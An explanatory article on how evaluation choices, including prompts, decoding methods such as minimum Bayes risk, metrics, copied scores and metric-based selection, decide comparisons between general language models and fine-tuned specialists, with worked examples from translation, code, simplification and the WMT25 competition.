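# General language models against task-specific fine-tuned models, and how evaluation choices decide the comparison

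## The two kinds of system and the choices behind a comparison

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next word is in a given text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these networks, and people ask them to translate, write programs, answer medical questions and sort documents. The older practice in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with text, was to build a separate system for each job and train it on examples of that job. Both approaches are still in use, and researchers regularly compare them.

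A general model is a language model trained to follow instructions of any kind. Users apply it to a task using only a prompt (the text they type in). A specialist model has been trained, or trained further, for a single task or domain. People deciding whether to rent a general model or build a specialist one want to know which does the job better. Published answers conflict, often more because of how researchers set up the test than because of the systems.

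### How developers make a general model

Pre-training comes first and uses most of the data. A program splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of these:

$$p(\text{text})=p(x_1)\times p(x_2\mid x_1)\times p(x_3\mid x_1,x_2)\times\cdots$$

Here $x_1$ is the first token, $x_2$ the second and so on, and the upright bar means "given". The probabilities depend on the network's weights, which are numbers that training adjusts, batch by batch, to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. About 60% of the training mix came from a filtered crawl of the web, and the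 rest came from selected web pages, books and English Wikipedia. Training does not check whether a text is true. A high probability therefore means that a text is typical of the language, not that it is correct, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) explains.

A model that has only been pre-trained continues text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. Instruction tuning corrects this by training the model further on many tasks phrased as instructions, with the desired answers. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tuned a 137-billion-weight model on over 60 datasets, then tested it on types of task they had left out of the training. The tuned model beat GPT-3, prompted with instructions alone, on 20 of 25 datasets.

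The last stage trains on preferences or some other reward. The best-known early version is InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built in three steps:

- OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote model answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on these demonstrations (about 13,000 prompts).
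- The contractors ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict which output a contractor would prefer (33,000 prompts).
- A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusted the language model so that its outputs scored higher with the reward model (31,000 prompts).

When a program can check an answer, as with a sum or a piece of code, the reward can come from that check instead of from people.

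### What counts as a specialist

The most specialised form is a network trained from scratch, with random weights at the start and nothing but data for its task, such as pairs of sentences in two languages. Far more common today is fine-tuning: someone takes an existing language model and continues its training on examples of one task, or on rewards for doing it well. This can change every weight, or very few. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), one of the cheap methods that Han, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm*, survey, the original weight matrix $W_0$ stays fixed and training adjusts only a small correction to it:

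$$W' = W_0 + BA$$

The matrices $B$ and $A$ are long and thin. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 8, they contain about 65,000 numbers in total, or 0.4% of the nearly 17 million in the original.

A specialist can also be a general model with unchanged weights, run inside software written for the task. The software might look up documents before the model answers, or have the model write many programs and then test them to choose which one to submit.

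The difference between the two kinds of system is a matter of degree. Many specialists are fine-tuned general models, and general models are themselves fine-tuned, but on a wide range of tasks. How wide that range is also varies. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of academic language tasks and compared the two resulting models with InstructGPT on prompts from OpenAI's customers. Against a common baseline, InstructGPT won 73% of the time and the other two each won less than 30%. The two losing models could fairly be called specialists in benchmarks, since classification is a staple of academic test sets but made up only 3.5% of the customers' prompts, which mostly asked for open-ended writing.

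### Prompts

Brown and colleagues set the standard terms for prompting a model without updating its weights. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, while a few-shot prompt also contains worked examples (usually 10 to 100 for GPT-3) for the model to follow. How much the examples help varies by task. They raised GPT-3's score from 14.4% to 41.5% on the question set WebQuestions, but only from 64.3% to 71.2% on the trivia set TriviaQA. Brown and colleagues suspected that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of their answers, were unlike GPT-3's pre-training data.

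The wording of a prompt can also change the score. In *Is ChatGPT a General-Purpose Natural Language Processing Task Solver?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT answered 23.8% of a set of primary-school maths problems correctly. It scored 78.9% with the added line "Let's think step by step" and a follow-up prompt to extract the answer. (Many current models have a thinking mode that writes out such steps without the added line.) Effects of this size are one reason why *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists sensitivity to small changes in wording among the main drawbacks of prompting.

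### Decoding

At each step, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a rule called the decoding method chooses the next token.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. It is simple and repeatable, but it can miss a more probable sequence. Suppose one opening token has probability 0.6 and its best continuation has probability 0.3, while another has probability 0.4 and a continuation with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding takes the first path, which has a total probability of 0.18, and misses the second, which has 0.36.

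Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial texts. It repeatedly extends each by one token and keeps the most probable few, then returns the best complete text. It works well when the input largely determines the output, as in translation, but in open-ended writing it tends to produce bland text or repetitive loops. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) made this failure widely known.

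Sampling draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Temperature adjusts these probabilities before the draw by replacing each probability $\pi(v)$ with one proportional to $\pi(v)^{1/T}$. A temperature $T$ near zero gives almost the same result as greedy decoding, and a high one brings all tokens closer to equal chances.

Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, excludes the least likely tokens before drawing one. It keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, often 0.9 or 0.95. Aboulalaâ justifies the cutoff by calculating that if implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one, and everything after it builds on the mistake.

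Other procedures generate a batch of outputs and then choose among them. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, for example, keeps the output that is on average most similar to the rest.

*A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found that the effect of the decoding method depends on the task, the size of the model and whether the model has had instruction or preference training. It also warns that most earlier advice on decoding came from experiments on task-specific models and may not carry over to general ones. Sometimes the choice makes almost no difference. *EVALOOOP* (2025) tested how many times a model can turn a program into a description and back before the program breaks. Across 13 models, the average was 6.38 rounds with greedy decoding and 6.37 with temperature sampling.

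### How researchers score the outputs

Automatic metrics are programs. For classification, the program counts correct answers or computes the F1 score, $2pr/(p+r)$, where $p$ is the share of the system's positive calls that are correct and $r$ is the share of true cases that it finds. For translations and summaries, the program usually compares the output with a reference, a version written by a person. BLEU and ROUGE count shared words and phrases, while newer metrics are neural networks, some trained to predict the rating a person would give. For code, the program runs tests on the code the system wrote.

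Word-overlap scores are easy to compute and reproduce, but they can be hard to interpret. Qin and colleagues found that ChatGPT scored lower on ROUGE than the earlier GPT-3.5 when summarising chat conversations (31.0 against 32.4). They suspected that ChatGPT was too wordy, because its summaries averaged 36.6 words and the references averaged 20. When they told it to stay under 25 words, the average length dropped to 22.8 words, but the score fell further, to 30.6. They concluded that the limit had harmed the summaries. They may be right, but ROUGE alone can't distinguish a worse summary from a good one that uses different words.

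Human rating avoids that problem, but it is slow and expensive, and it can reverse the ranking. Ouyang and colleagues' raters preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to a version of GPT-3 with more than a hundred times as many. Yet preference training had lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including French-to-English translation, until the researchers mixed some pre-training back in. Ratings also depend on who gives them. In this study, the same pool of contractors supplied the training data and judged the results, though a second group that had produced no training data showed about the same preferences.

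The newest option is the LLM judge, a language model prompted to score an output or to choose between two. It can give a high score to a good answer that shares few words with the reference, and it costs far less than a panel of people. But its verdicts can change with the choice of model and the wording of the prompt.

### Where the question came from

The first widely read comparisons date from 2020 and 2023. Their methods are still in use, but their scores are out of date because developers have since replaced the models they covered several times.

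Brown and colleagues compared GPT-3's scores with a row labelled "Fine-tuned SOTA" (state of the art), using figures from other groups' papers. (GPT-3 had no instruction tuning, so strictly it was a base for building a general model.) On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, few-shot GPT-3 averaged 71.8 and the best fine-tuned system 89.0. GPT-3 beat a fine-tuned BERT-Large, an older and much smaller model, which scored 69.0. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 had the highest score in the table, 71.2%, against 68.0% for a fine-tuned system that could also search 21 million documents. On Natural Questions, that fine-tuned system scored 44.5 and GPT-3 scored 29.9.

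Few-shot GPT-3 scored higher on BLEU than the best supervised translation systems in the table for French to English (39.2 against 35.0) and German to English (40.6 against 40.2). Brown and colleagues declined to claim a win because, they wrote, they did not know the translation literature well and doubted that the figures they had found were the real state of the art.

Three years later, Kocoń, Cichecki and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT on 25 tasks, from spam detection to emotion recognition, in *ChatGPT: Jack of all trades, master of none*. It scored below the best specialist on every task, averaging 56.5 against 73.7. The researchers ran the specialist themselves for 14 tasks and copied a published score for the other 11. In their table, which marks the copied scores, the average gap is 13.2 points where they ran the specialist and 22.3 where they copied its score. Copying probably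 didn't cause the difference. Four of the 11 tasks are variants of a single exercise, guessing which emotions a particular person would see in a Reddit comment, and without them the gap for copied scores drops to 11.2. These four variants also lower ChatGPT's overall average, so even an average over 25 tasks depends on which tasks are chosen.

Qin and colleagues also found that zero-shot ChatGPT trailed "fine-tuning" on most of 20 datasets. That label is misleading for the 13 reasoning datasets, where the fine-tuning row repeats the scores of other large models, chiefly Google's PaLM and OpenAI's Codex, which had received examples in a prompt and no fine-tuning. The finding therefore rests on the other seven datasets, where true specialists beat ChatGPT every time. Their margins ranged from 4 points on sentiment and on yes-or-no reading questions to 41 on named entity recognition, the task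 of marking people, places and organisations in a text (94.6 against 53.2). ChatGPT did worst on the "miscellaneous" entity category, scoring 4.1. Qin and colleagues suggest this was partly because its idea of what belongs in that category differed from the dataset's. A specialist learns the annotators' conventions from thousands of labelled examples, and a short instruction doesn't convey them.

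### The choices in every comparison

Anyone who sets a general model against a specialist has to settle the following, whether or not the write-up mentions them.

- Which models, in which versions. When Kocoń and colleagues repeated five tasks with GPT-4, it came within 1% to 6% of the specialist on two tests of logical inference. On two emotion tasks it did worse than the older ChatGPT.
- Which prompt, with how many examples, and how much effort went into it. New prompt patterns raised ChatGPT's score on Polish consumer reviews by up to 14.8 points, a little under half its gap to the specialist, although Kocoń and colleagues had also switched to a different interface in the meantime.
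- Which decoding method, and how much computing per answer. GPT-3's free-text answers came from beam search with four beams. For multiple-choice questions Brown and colleagues decoded nothing and compared the probabilities of the options, and on three datasets they adjusted the formula because the adjustment had helped on development data.
- Which metric, and if people or an LLM judge do the scoring, which people or which judge.
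- Which test data, and whether either model has met it before. Brown and colleagues tried to remove benchmark questions from GPT-3's training text, but a bug left some in and retraining would have cost too much. A subtler leak is to pick the best of several designs by its test score; as Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, explains, the test then no longer shows how the chosen design will do on new data.
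- Whether the rival's score is measured or copied. Kocoń and colleagues re-ran specialists where they could because the original papers had often divided the data differently, so that a copied score might refer to other test questions.

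## Decoding the same models in different ways: translation, code and simplification

Decoding is the easiest of these choices to study in isolation, because researchers can vary it without changing the model's weights. The effect can be large. *Improving Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Multi-Prompt* (Heineman, Dou and Xu, 2024) tests CodeLlama 70B, a code model from Meta, on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems. The model solved about 48% of the problems with one program per problem. With 20 programs per problem and a rule for choosing among them, it solved 61.6%, and when the 20 came from differently worded prompts, 68.9%. GPT-3.5 solved 68.3% with 20 programs and a single prompt. Compared with that GPT-3.5 score, CodeLlama is 20 points behind, 7 points behind or slightly ahead, depending on how it is decoded.

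### Choosing the most typical output

Where greedy decoding and beam search look for a probable text, MBR decoding looks for the most typical one in a batch of samples:

$$\hat h=\underset{h\in H}{\arg\max}\ \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}u(h,r)$$

Here $H$ is the set of candidates and $R$ is a set of texts sampled from the same model. The utility $u(h,r)$ is the score a metric gives candidate $h$ when $r$ serves as the reference. At this stage there is no human reference, so the samples stand in for one. $H$ and $R$ are usually the same batch. ("Risk" is the statistician's word for expected loss, and minimising it amounts to maximising expected utility.)

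Suppose a model translates the German sentence *Er saß auf der Bank*, where *Bank* can mean a bench or a financial bank. It draws 20 translations, which turn out to be three different texts, and a metric that is sensitive to meaning gives these utilities:

| Candidate | Times drawn | Utility against A | Against B | Against C | Mean over the 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: He sat on the bank. | 8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.52 |
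| B: He sat on the bench. | 7 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.63 |
| C: He was sitting on the bench. | 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.61 |

For B, the mean is (8 × 0.2 + 7 × 1.0 + 5 × 0.8) / 20 = 0.63. A method that selects the most probable text would return A, even though 12 of the 20 samples put the man on a bench. A is the most probable only because those 12 are split between two phrasings. MBR selects B because similar phrasings raise each other's scores.

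The rule relies on the model being right more often than wrong. If 15 of the 20 samples had contained the mistaken "bank" and the other five had been B, MBR would always have returned "bank", while a single random draw would have been right a quarter of the time.

Researchers were using MBR for machine translation by 2004. Later work replaced word overlap as the utility with neural metrics such as BLEURT and COMET. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* points out that these metrics' scores match human ratings more closely. For tasks with a final answer, $u$ can be 1 when two outputs give the same answer and 0 otherwise, which makes MBR a majority vote, known as self-consistency.

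Reranking is a related method that takes less computation than MBR. It scores each candidate separately with a metric that needs no reference, then picks the one with the highest score. For 100 candidates, reranking takes 100 calculations, while MBR takes about 10,000 because it compares every candidate with every other.

### A bank of prompts

A batch is only useful if its outputs differ. Raising the temperature adds variety, but eventually fills the batch with bad text. Heineman and colleagues varied the prompt instead, after noticing that no single wording gave the best result on every sentence. Their method, multi-prompt decoding, has three steps.

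1. Build a bank of prompts. For simplification, the researchers wrote 10 instructions and had GPT-4 Turbo paraphrase them. For code, GPT-4 Turbo wrote a separate set of prompts for each problem. For translation, the worked examples in the prompt mattered more than the instruction, so each prompt contained different examples from older test sets.
2. Sample candidates. In translation and simplification, the software favours prompts that often produced the best output on a held-out fifth of the data, and drops the least successful ones. The model then writes its candidates with top-p sampling ($p$ = 0.95, temperature 0.9).
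3. Select one by MBR. The utility was COMET for translation and LENS, a metric trained on human ratings of simplified sentences, for simplification. For code, the software discards programs that are empty or do not compile. It then runs the rest on the examples in the problem description and keeps the program whose outputs agree with the most others.

The main experiments used Llama 2 7B Chat for simplifying Wikipedia sentences, ALMA-7B-R for English-to-Czech translation and CodeLlama 13B Instruct for HumanEval, with up to 500 candidates per input. The prompt bank beat a single prompt on all three tasks. Across all the models tested, the gains reached about 7 points on HumanEval and 5 on LENS.

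The prompt bank improved translation mostly through variety, but it improved simplification almost entirely through better prompts. With 100 candidates, the bank raised COMET, the translation score, from 88.93 to 90.36, and LENS, the simplification score, from 74.67 to 79.08. Drawing prompts from the bank at random, without favouring the successful ones, raised COMET to 89.98, about three quarters of the full gain, but raised LENS only to 74.91.

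The baseline lacked this advantage because Heineman and colleagues picked its single prompt at random. In an appendix, they used the most successful prompt instead. This narrowed the gap in translation, and in simplification the single prompt outperformed the prompt bank when there were few candidates.

Another problem is that some of the code prompts may contain hints from a stronger model. The instruction to GPT-4 Turbo was to write a variation on the problem description, and it included the line "You may be creative in proposing potential solutions". Both conditions used the same bank of prompts, but a batch built from many prompts has more chances to include a good hint than a batch built from one.

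### Unequal decoding between the two sides

Heineman and colleagues also asked whether general models outperform models trained for one task, and concluded that with a prompt bank they do. These are the main scores behind that conclusion:

| Task, metric and candidates | System | Copied score | One prompt | Prompt bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, % of problems solved, 20 candidates | StarCoder 2 15B | | 44.51 | 49.39 |
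| | CodeLlama 13B | | 43.29 | 48.17 |
| | GPT-3.5 | | 68.29 | 73.78 |
| | GPT-4 | | 81.71 | 82.93 |
| Simplification, LENS, 100 candidates | T5 11B, fine-tuned | 74.4 | | |
| | Llama 2 7B Chat | | 75.71 | 80.38 |
| | Llama 2 13B Chat | | 78.19 | 80.27 |
| | GPT-4 | | 76.47 | 81.56 |
| Translation, COMET, 100 candidates | Winner at WMT 2022 | 91.9 | | |
| | Microsoft Translator | 90.6 | | |
| | ALMA 13B R | | 89.41 | 90.45 |
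| | GPT-3.5 | | 91.27 | 91.35 |
| | GPT-4 | | 92.24 | 92.47 |

Of the three models in the main experiments, only Llama 2 Chat is a general model. CodeLlama is Llama 2 with further training on at least 500 billion tokens of mostly code, and ALMA is a Llama model fine-tuned for translation.

In code, the designated specialist is StarCoder 2, a model trained from scratch on program code and not tuned to follow instructions. Like the other models, it had 20 candidates. With one prompt each, it beats CodeLlama 13B by two problems out of 164. CodeLlama wins by six if only it gets the prompt bank, but StarCoder 2 is again two ahead if both get it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lead by so much that decoding doesn't affect the order, though they may also be far larger.

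In simplification the specialist is T5 11B, a Google model fine-tuned on pairs of ordinary and simple Wikipedia sentences. Heineman and colleagues copied its score from *LENS* (2022), the paper that introduced the LENS metric, and they describe the specialists' results as coming from single-prompt MBR. T5 takes no written instruction, only control tokens, which are numbers that set properties such as how much to shorten the sentence. Varying these would have been the closest equivalent to a prompt bank, but the T5 runs used one fixed setting. Llama 2 13B leads T5 by 3.8 LENS points with one prompt, and the prompt bank adds another 2.1. Human raters in *LENS* put T5 11B, decoded with MBR, on a par with GPT-3.5, but in Heineman and colleagues' table GPT-3.5 is ahead by 2.5 LENS points with a single prompt.

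The translation scores come from *How Good Are GPT Models at Machine Translation?* (2023). Heineman and colleagues did not run the WMT winner or Microsoft Translator, so they did not control how those systems decoded or how many candidates they considered. GPT-4 beats the WMT winner by 0.34 points with one prompt and by 0.57 with the bank, while GPT-3.5 and ALMA stay behind even with the bank. Leads this small are fragile, since the paper reports two different scores for ALMA 7B with the bank and 100 candidates, 89.94 in one table and 90.36 in another.

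Both sides therefore had the same budget only in code. The larger budget also makes decoding much slower. On one graphics processor, standard decoding took 2.1 seconds per sentence for simplification and 2.2 for translation, while multi-prompt decoding with 100 candidates took 184 and 125 seconds. For code, the time rose from 4.7 to 39 seconds per problem. Once the candidates are generated in parallel, most of the remaining time is spent scoring every pair of candidates.

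### Which decoding suits which task

The rule for producing a single text also matters. Shi and colleagues ran 14 decoding methods on two versions of Llama 2 7B: the base model, which has only had pre-training, and the chat model, which has also had instruction and preference training. Eight methods were deterministic (greedy decoding, beam search and six newer variants) and six involved random draws. The tasks included code, maths, summaries, translation and continuing a news article or a book.

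For the base model, the best decoding method depended on how much freedom the task allowed. In German-to-English translation, beam search scored 30.1 on BLEU, greedy decoding 28.8 and top-p sampling 22.7. The order was reversed when the model continued news articles. On MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of machine texts resembles human writing, beam search scored 41.3 and top-p sampling 95.2, because greedy decoding and beam search produced a lot of repetition. Some deterministic methods designed to prevent repetition did as well as sampling, so the problem was searching only for probable text rather than a lack of randomness.

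Temperature sampling came close to greedy decoding on translation (28.6), but its best results often came at temperatures of 0.1 or 0.2, which make it nearly greedy. Shi and colleagues tried no value of $p$ below 0.8, so they did not test top-p sampling in a nearly greedy form, which probably explains part of its deficit.

The chat model was much less sensitive to the decoding method. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, the base model scored between 7.8% and 21.2% depending on the method, and the chat model between 16.0% and 21.6%. Shi and colleagues measured sensitivity by dividing the standard deviation of the scores across methods by their mean. On MBPP it fell from 25.8% for the 7B base model to 9.1% for its chat version, and from 15.2% to 3.7% for the 70B pair. They left translation out of the chat tests because the chat model did it badly. They suggest that the chat model gives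 more of the probability to a single next token, and every method chooses the same token when it has nearly all the probability.

A decoding method's settings also matter less after chat training. Shi and colleagues normally tuned each method for each dataset, which isn't possible when a general model receives unpredictable requests. With one fixed temperature for every dataset, temperature sampling lost 11.6% of its average score on the base model and 3.9% on the chat model.

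Decoding still matters for chat models. On primary-school maths problems, the 7B chat model scored 28.8% with the best deterministic method and up to 37.8% with a majority vote over 20 sampled answers. Voting worked best with more randomness than single answers did (a temperature of 0.9 instead of 0.5), because a vote among near-identical answers adds little.

### Newer models

Work from 2025 and 2026 only partly repeats this pattern. The near-tie between greedy decoding and temperature sampling in *EVALOOOP* fits it. But *Language Ranker* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) found that the decoding method still made a large difference for some instruction-tuned models and a small one for others. Llama 3.1 8B solved 25.1% of a set of competition maths problems with a single random sample and 40.3% with beam search. For Qwen2.5 7B the figures were 68.7% and 67.9%. In function calling, where the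 model must choose the right software functions and fill in their arguments, beam search raised Llama's score from 10.6% to 27.0% and Qwen's from 57.0% to 68.0%.

Choosing among several outputs has held up better. Zhang and colleagues had each model write 10 answers and trained a ranking network with under half a million weights to pick one using the model's internal activity. With this ranker, Qwen2.5 32B's score rose from 75.9% to 81.3% in maths and from 68.2% to 74.6% on MBPP. But the ranker had learned from right and wrong answers to 1,000 maths problems or 374 programming problems from the same datasets, so the combined system is partly task-specific.

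In *Ladders in Chaos*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) drew 30 translations of each text from newer general models and used a reference-free metric to choose one. The average COMET score over six languages rose from 81.3 to 83.5 for Qwen3-32B and from 82.2 to 83.8 for GPT-4o-mini. All of these models are well behind the flagships of late 2026, which could gain less. In Heineman and colleagues' tests, the advantage of a prompt bank over a single prompt shrank to 1.2 points on code and 0.2 on translation for GPT-4, but was still 5.1 on simplification.

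### Why selecting by a metric inflates it

An output's score on a metric is its true quality plus some error:

$$s_i=q_i+e_i$$

Selecting the highest $s_i$ favours both high-quality candidates and those whose scores are raised by error. If 128 candidates were equally good and the errors were independent and normally distributed, the winner's score would exceed its quality by about 2.6 standard deviations of the error, on average, even though it was no better a translation than the others. Real errors are not independent, since similar candidates receive similar scores, so the actual effect is smaller, but it still inflates the winner's score. MBR scores candidates against one another and the final test scores them against a human reference, but both use the same network, with the same biases.

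*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) measured this with Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and 128 samples per text. It scored translations with MetricX, a neural metric that estimates the severity of errors from 0 to 25, where lower is better. Greedy translations scored 1.58. MBR with MetricX as the utility scored 0.656, less than half as high, but human ratings did not support an improvement of that size.

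Using a different metric for the final test helps only partly, because neural metrics learn from overlapping collections of human ratings and share some errors. If the errors of two equally noisy metrics have correlation $\rho$, then in the simple model above the second metric shows a fraction $\rho$ of the first metric's inflation. Kovacs and colleagues found that neural metrics overrated MBR output even when a different neural metric had selected it. People preferred translations selected by several metrics together to those selected by one.

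Heineman and colleagues' cross-checks show that scores depend heavily on the metric used to select outputs. With a single prompt, Llama 2 7B scored 70.5 on LENS when they selected by LENS, and 51.5 when they selected by SARI, an older word-overlap metric for simplification. That 19-point difference is several times the margin between Llama and the fine-tuned T5. Using the prompt bank instead, while still selecting by LENS, raised the LENS score by 5.8 points and slightly lowered the SARI score. Heineman and colleagues suspect that their test set has too few references for SARI to be reliable. In translation, ALMA 7B scored 83.4 on the metric XCOMET when they selected by XCOMET, 73.4 when they selected by COMET, and 65.3 when they selected by MetricX.

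GPT-4's lead over the WMT winner is therefore very weak evidence that it translates better. The lead is only a third of a COMET point, GPT-4's outputs were selected by COMET from 100 candidates, and the winner's score was copied. In simplification, the bias from selecting with the scoring metric partly cancels because the T5 runs also used LENS for selection, but a more varied set of candidates also creates more chances to select an output that LENS overrates. The code results are the most trustworthy, because selection is based on agreement among programs and the final score comes from running tests.

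### Sequential sampling and pairwise judging

The methods so far draw each candidate independently, whereas sequential sampling feeds a translation back to the model with a request such as "Please translate again for a better version." In *Ladders in Chaos*, one round of this raised the COMET score of Qwen3-32B from 81.3 to 82.1 without any selection. After about five rounds the scores levelled off and sometimes fell. With 30 rounds and a metric to choose among the translations, the result depended on the scoring metric. Independent sampling was slightly ahead on COMET (83.5 against 83.3), but sequential sampling was ahead on MetricX (2.69 against 3.01, where lower is better).

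People who compared the two sets of translations found that the sequential ones read better but were less accurate. Wu and colleagues suggest that the source text loses influence as the conversation grows. Shortening the history to only the first and latest translations raised COMET to 83.7, above the score for independent sampling.

Wu and colleagues found that part of this kind of gain comes from context the model lacked in the first round, although researchers often credit it to the model's ability to reflect on its work. They cut documents into pairs of consecutive sentences, so that each sentence they compared came first in one pair and second in another. In the first round, the model translated a sentence worse when it came first, because the model had not yet written anything around it. In the second round, when the model could see the whole draft, this gap nearly closed.

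The University of Amsterdam group behind that study used the method for UvA-MT, its entry in the 2026 round of WMT, an annual machine translation competition. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with no fine-tuning. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each write eight successive translations, seeing only the latest one each time. Gemini 3.5 Flash then acts as an LLM judge, comparing every pair from the same model twice, with the order swapped, because LLM judges tend to favour translations in a particular position. A win counts 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and the translation with the highest total wins. Each model's winner is then compared with all of the other model's candidates. This takes 142 judgements per text, while a full tournament among the 16 translations would take 240.

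The group chose a judge over a metric after testing both against human scores from the previous year's competition. For each of about 200 texts per language, they took eight translations from different systems and checked how well each method reproduced the human ranking. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement, the judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 22.4 for Chinese and 30.6 for Russian, while the best metric scored 5.2 and 8.6. Finding the single best translation, which decoding requires, was harder. The judge found it for 36.0% of the Russian texts and 20.2% of the Chinese ones, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. One version of MetricX reached 18.2% on the Chinese texts.

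The test was also easier than the real job in one respect, because it mixed translations from up to 18 systems. In the competition entry, the judge first chooses among eight drafts by the same model, which are likely to be much more alike. The judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, then chooses between its own translation and one by GPT-5.4, so any preference for its own style affects which translation the group submits.

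## Translation at WMT: metrics rank a specialist first, human raters a general model

UvA-MT entered the general task of WMT, a yearly machine translation conference. Every system translates the same new texts, and both human raters and automatic metrics score the results, so each round also tests the metrics. In 2025, a small specialist scored highest on the metrics, but a general model scored highest with the human raters.

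### The 2025 competition

Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) compare 60 systems in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. Participating teams entered 36 of them, mostly language models they had fine-tuned for translation. The organisers added the other 24: 20 language models, three online translation services and NLLB, an older kind of translation network.

Human raters covered 16 language pairs. The organisers collected recent texts to keep the test out of the systems' training data. The English texts were opinion pieces from February 2025, social media threads from March and April, an amateur story published in April, and speech recognition transcripts of YouTube clips. Each type came to about 9,000 words. For news, social media and speech, the organisers used a neural network to predict, from the source text alone, how well systems would translate each document.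 They kept the documents with the lowest predicted quality and removed garbled ones by hand.

The organisers gave every language model they added the same zero-shot prompt, which asked for a whole document at once, at temperature zero. If a model lost the paragraph breaks, they had it translate paragraph by paragraph instead. GPT-4.1 translated 97% of the material as whole documents, and Llama 3.1 8B only 27%. Participating teams could choose their own prompts and decoding, and 11 of them used minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. The general models therefore competed without any tuning against specialists that their developers could optimise for the task.

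### AutoRank and its metrics

Rating all 60 systems by hand would have cost too much, so the organisers used AutoRank to choose about 18 for each language pair. Eight places went to the best open models of up to 20 billion parameters, and the rest to the highest-ranked remaining systems. For systems that were not chosen, the AutoRank position became the official result.

For most pairs, AutoRank combines five scores from three sources:

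- XCOMET and CometKiwi belong to the COMET family of metrics. A COMET-type metric is a multilingual neural network that converts the source, the translation and usually a reference into lists of numbers representing their meaning, and then computes a quality score from those lists. It learns to do this from ratings that people gave to earlier translations, many of them at WMT. XCOMET also marks the errors it detects. CometKiwi works without a reference.
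- MetricX also learns from human ratings. WMT's tables put a minus sign in front of its error score, so that higher is better.
- GEMBA-ESA is a prompt for an LLM judge. It names the target language and asks for a score from 0 to 100. The organisers ran it with two judges, GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A, neither of which saw a reference.

The five scores have different ranges. AutoRank converts the average score $x_s$ of system $s$ on each metric to a common scale:

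$$z_s=\frac{x_s-\text{median}}{\text{maximum}-\text{25th percentile}}$$

The median, maximum and percentile are calculated over all systems for that language pair. The formula divides by the distance from the best score to the 25th percentile, rather than to the worst score, so that one broken system doesn't compress the differences between the others. AutoRank then averages the five values of $z_s$ and rescales the averages so that the best system gets 1 and the worst gets $N$, the number of systems.

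Nobody has shown that the neural metrics work for Bhojpuri and Maasai, two languages with little training data. The organisers used only chrF++ for these languages, which counts the short character and word sequences that a translation shares with the reference.

### Error Span Annotation

In Error Span Annotation (ESA), a rater reads a document beside its translation, highlights each error and marks it as minor or major. The rater then gives each segment, usually a paragraph of about 100 words, a score from 0 to 100. Raters highlight the errors first so that they have them in mind when scoring. For the speech texts, raters watched the video instead of reading the transcript.

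To save money, the organisers had people rate only half of the test set, made up of the texts that the systems had translated most differently. Each segment got two ratings. A system's human score is its average over all these segments, and a significance test then sorts the systems into clusters whose ranks do not overlap. For English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese, the organisers used an older protocol, MQM, in which raters also classify each error and a formula adds up the penalties, so a perfect score is 0.

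### Different winners

Shy-hunyuan-MT, a translation model with 7 billion weights, led AutoRank in every language pair except English to Bhojpuri. It belongs to Tencent's Hunyuan family, as does the later model in *Hy-MT3* (2026). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with human raters, reaching the top cluster of machine systems in 14 of the 16 pairs. In four of those 14, only the human reference ranked above it.

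Human raters scored Shy best among the small open systems in 10 language pairs. Across the 14 pairs with ESA scores, it trailed Gemini by a median of only about 3 points. It also scored higher than GPT-4.1 in 6 of the 15 pairs where people rated both. But it failed in two languages, scoring 1.7 in Bhojpuri, where Gemini scored 94.9, and 3.2 in Egyptian Arabic.

Kocmi and colleagues suggest that Shy's training explains its high AutoRank position. Its developers used reinforcement learning with rewards from XCOMET-XXL (a larger version of a metric in AutoRank) and GEMBA with DeepSeek V3 as the judge. Such training also reinforces outputs that the metric overrates, so it can inflate scores, as can selecting outputs by the scoring metric. Kocmi and colleagues saw similar drops from AutoRank to human rank for other systems, at least some of which had used metrics in training or reranking.

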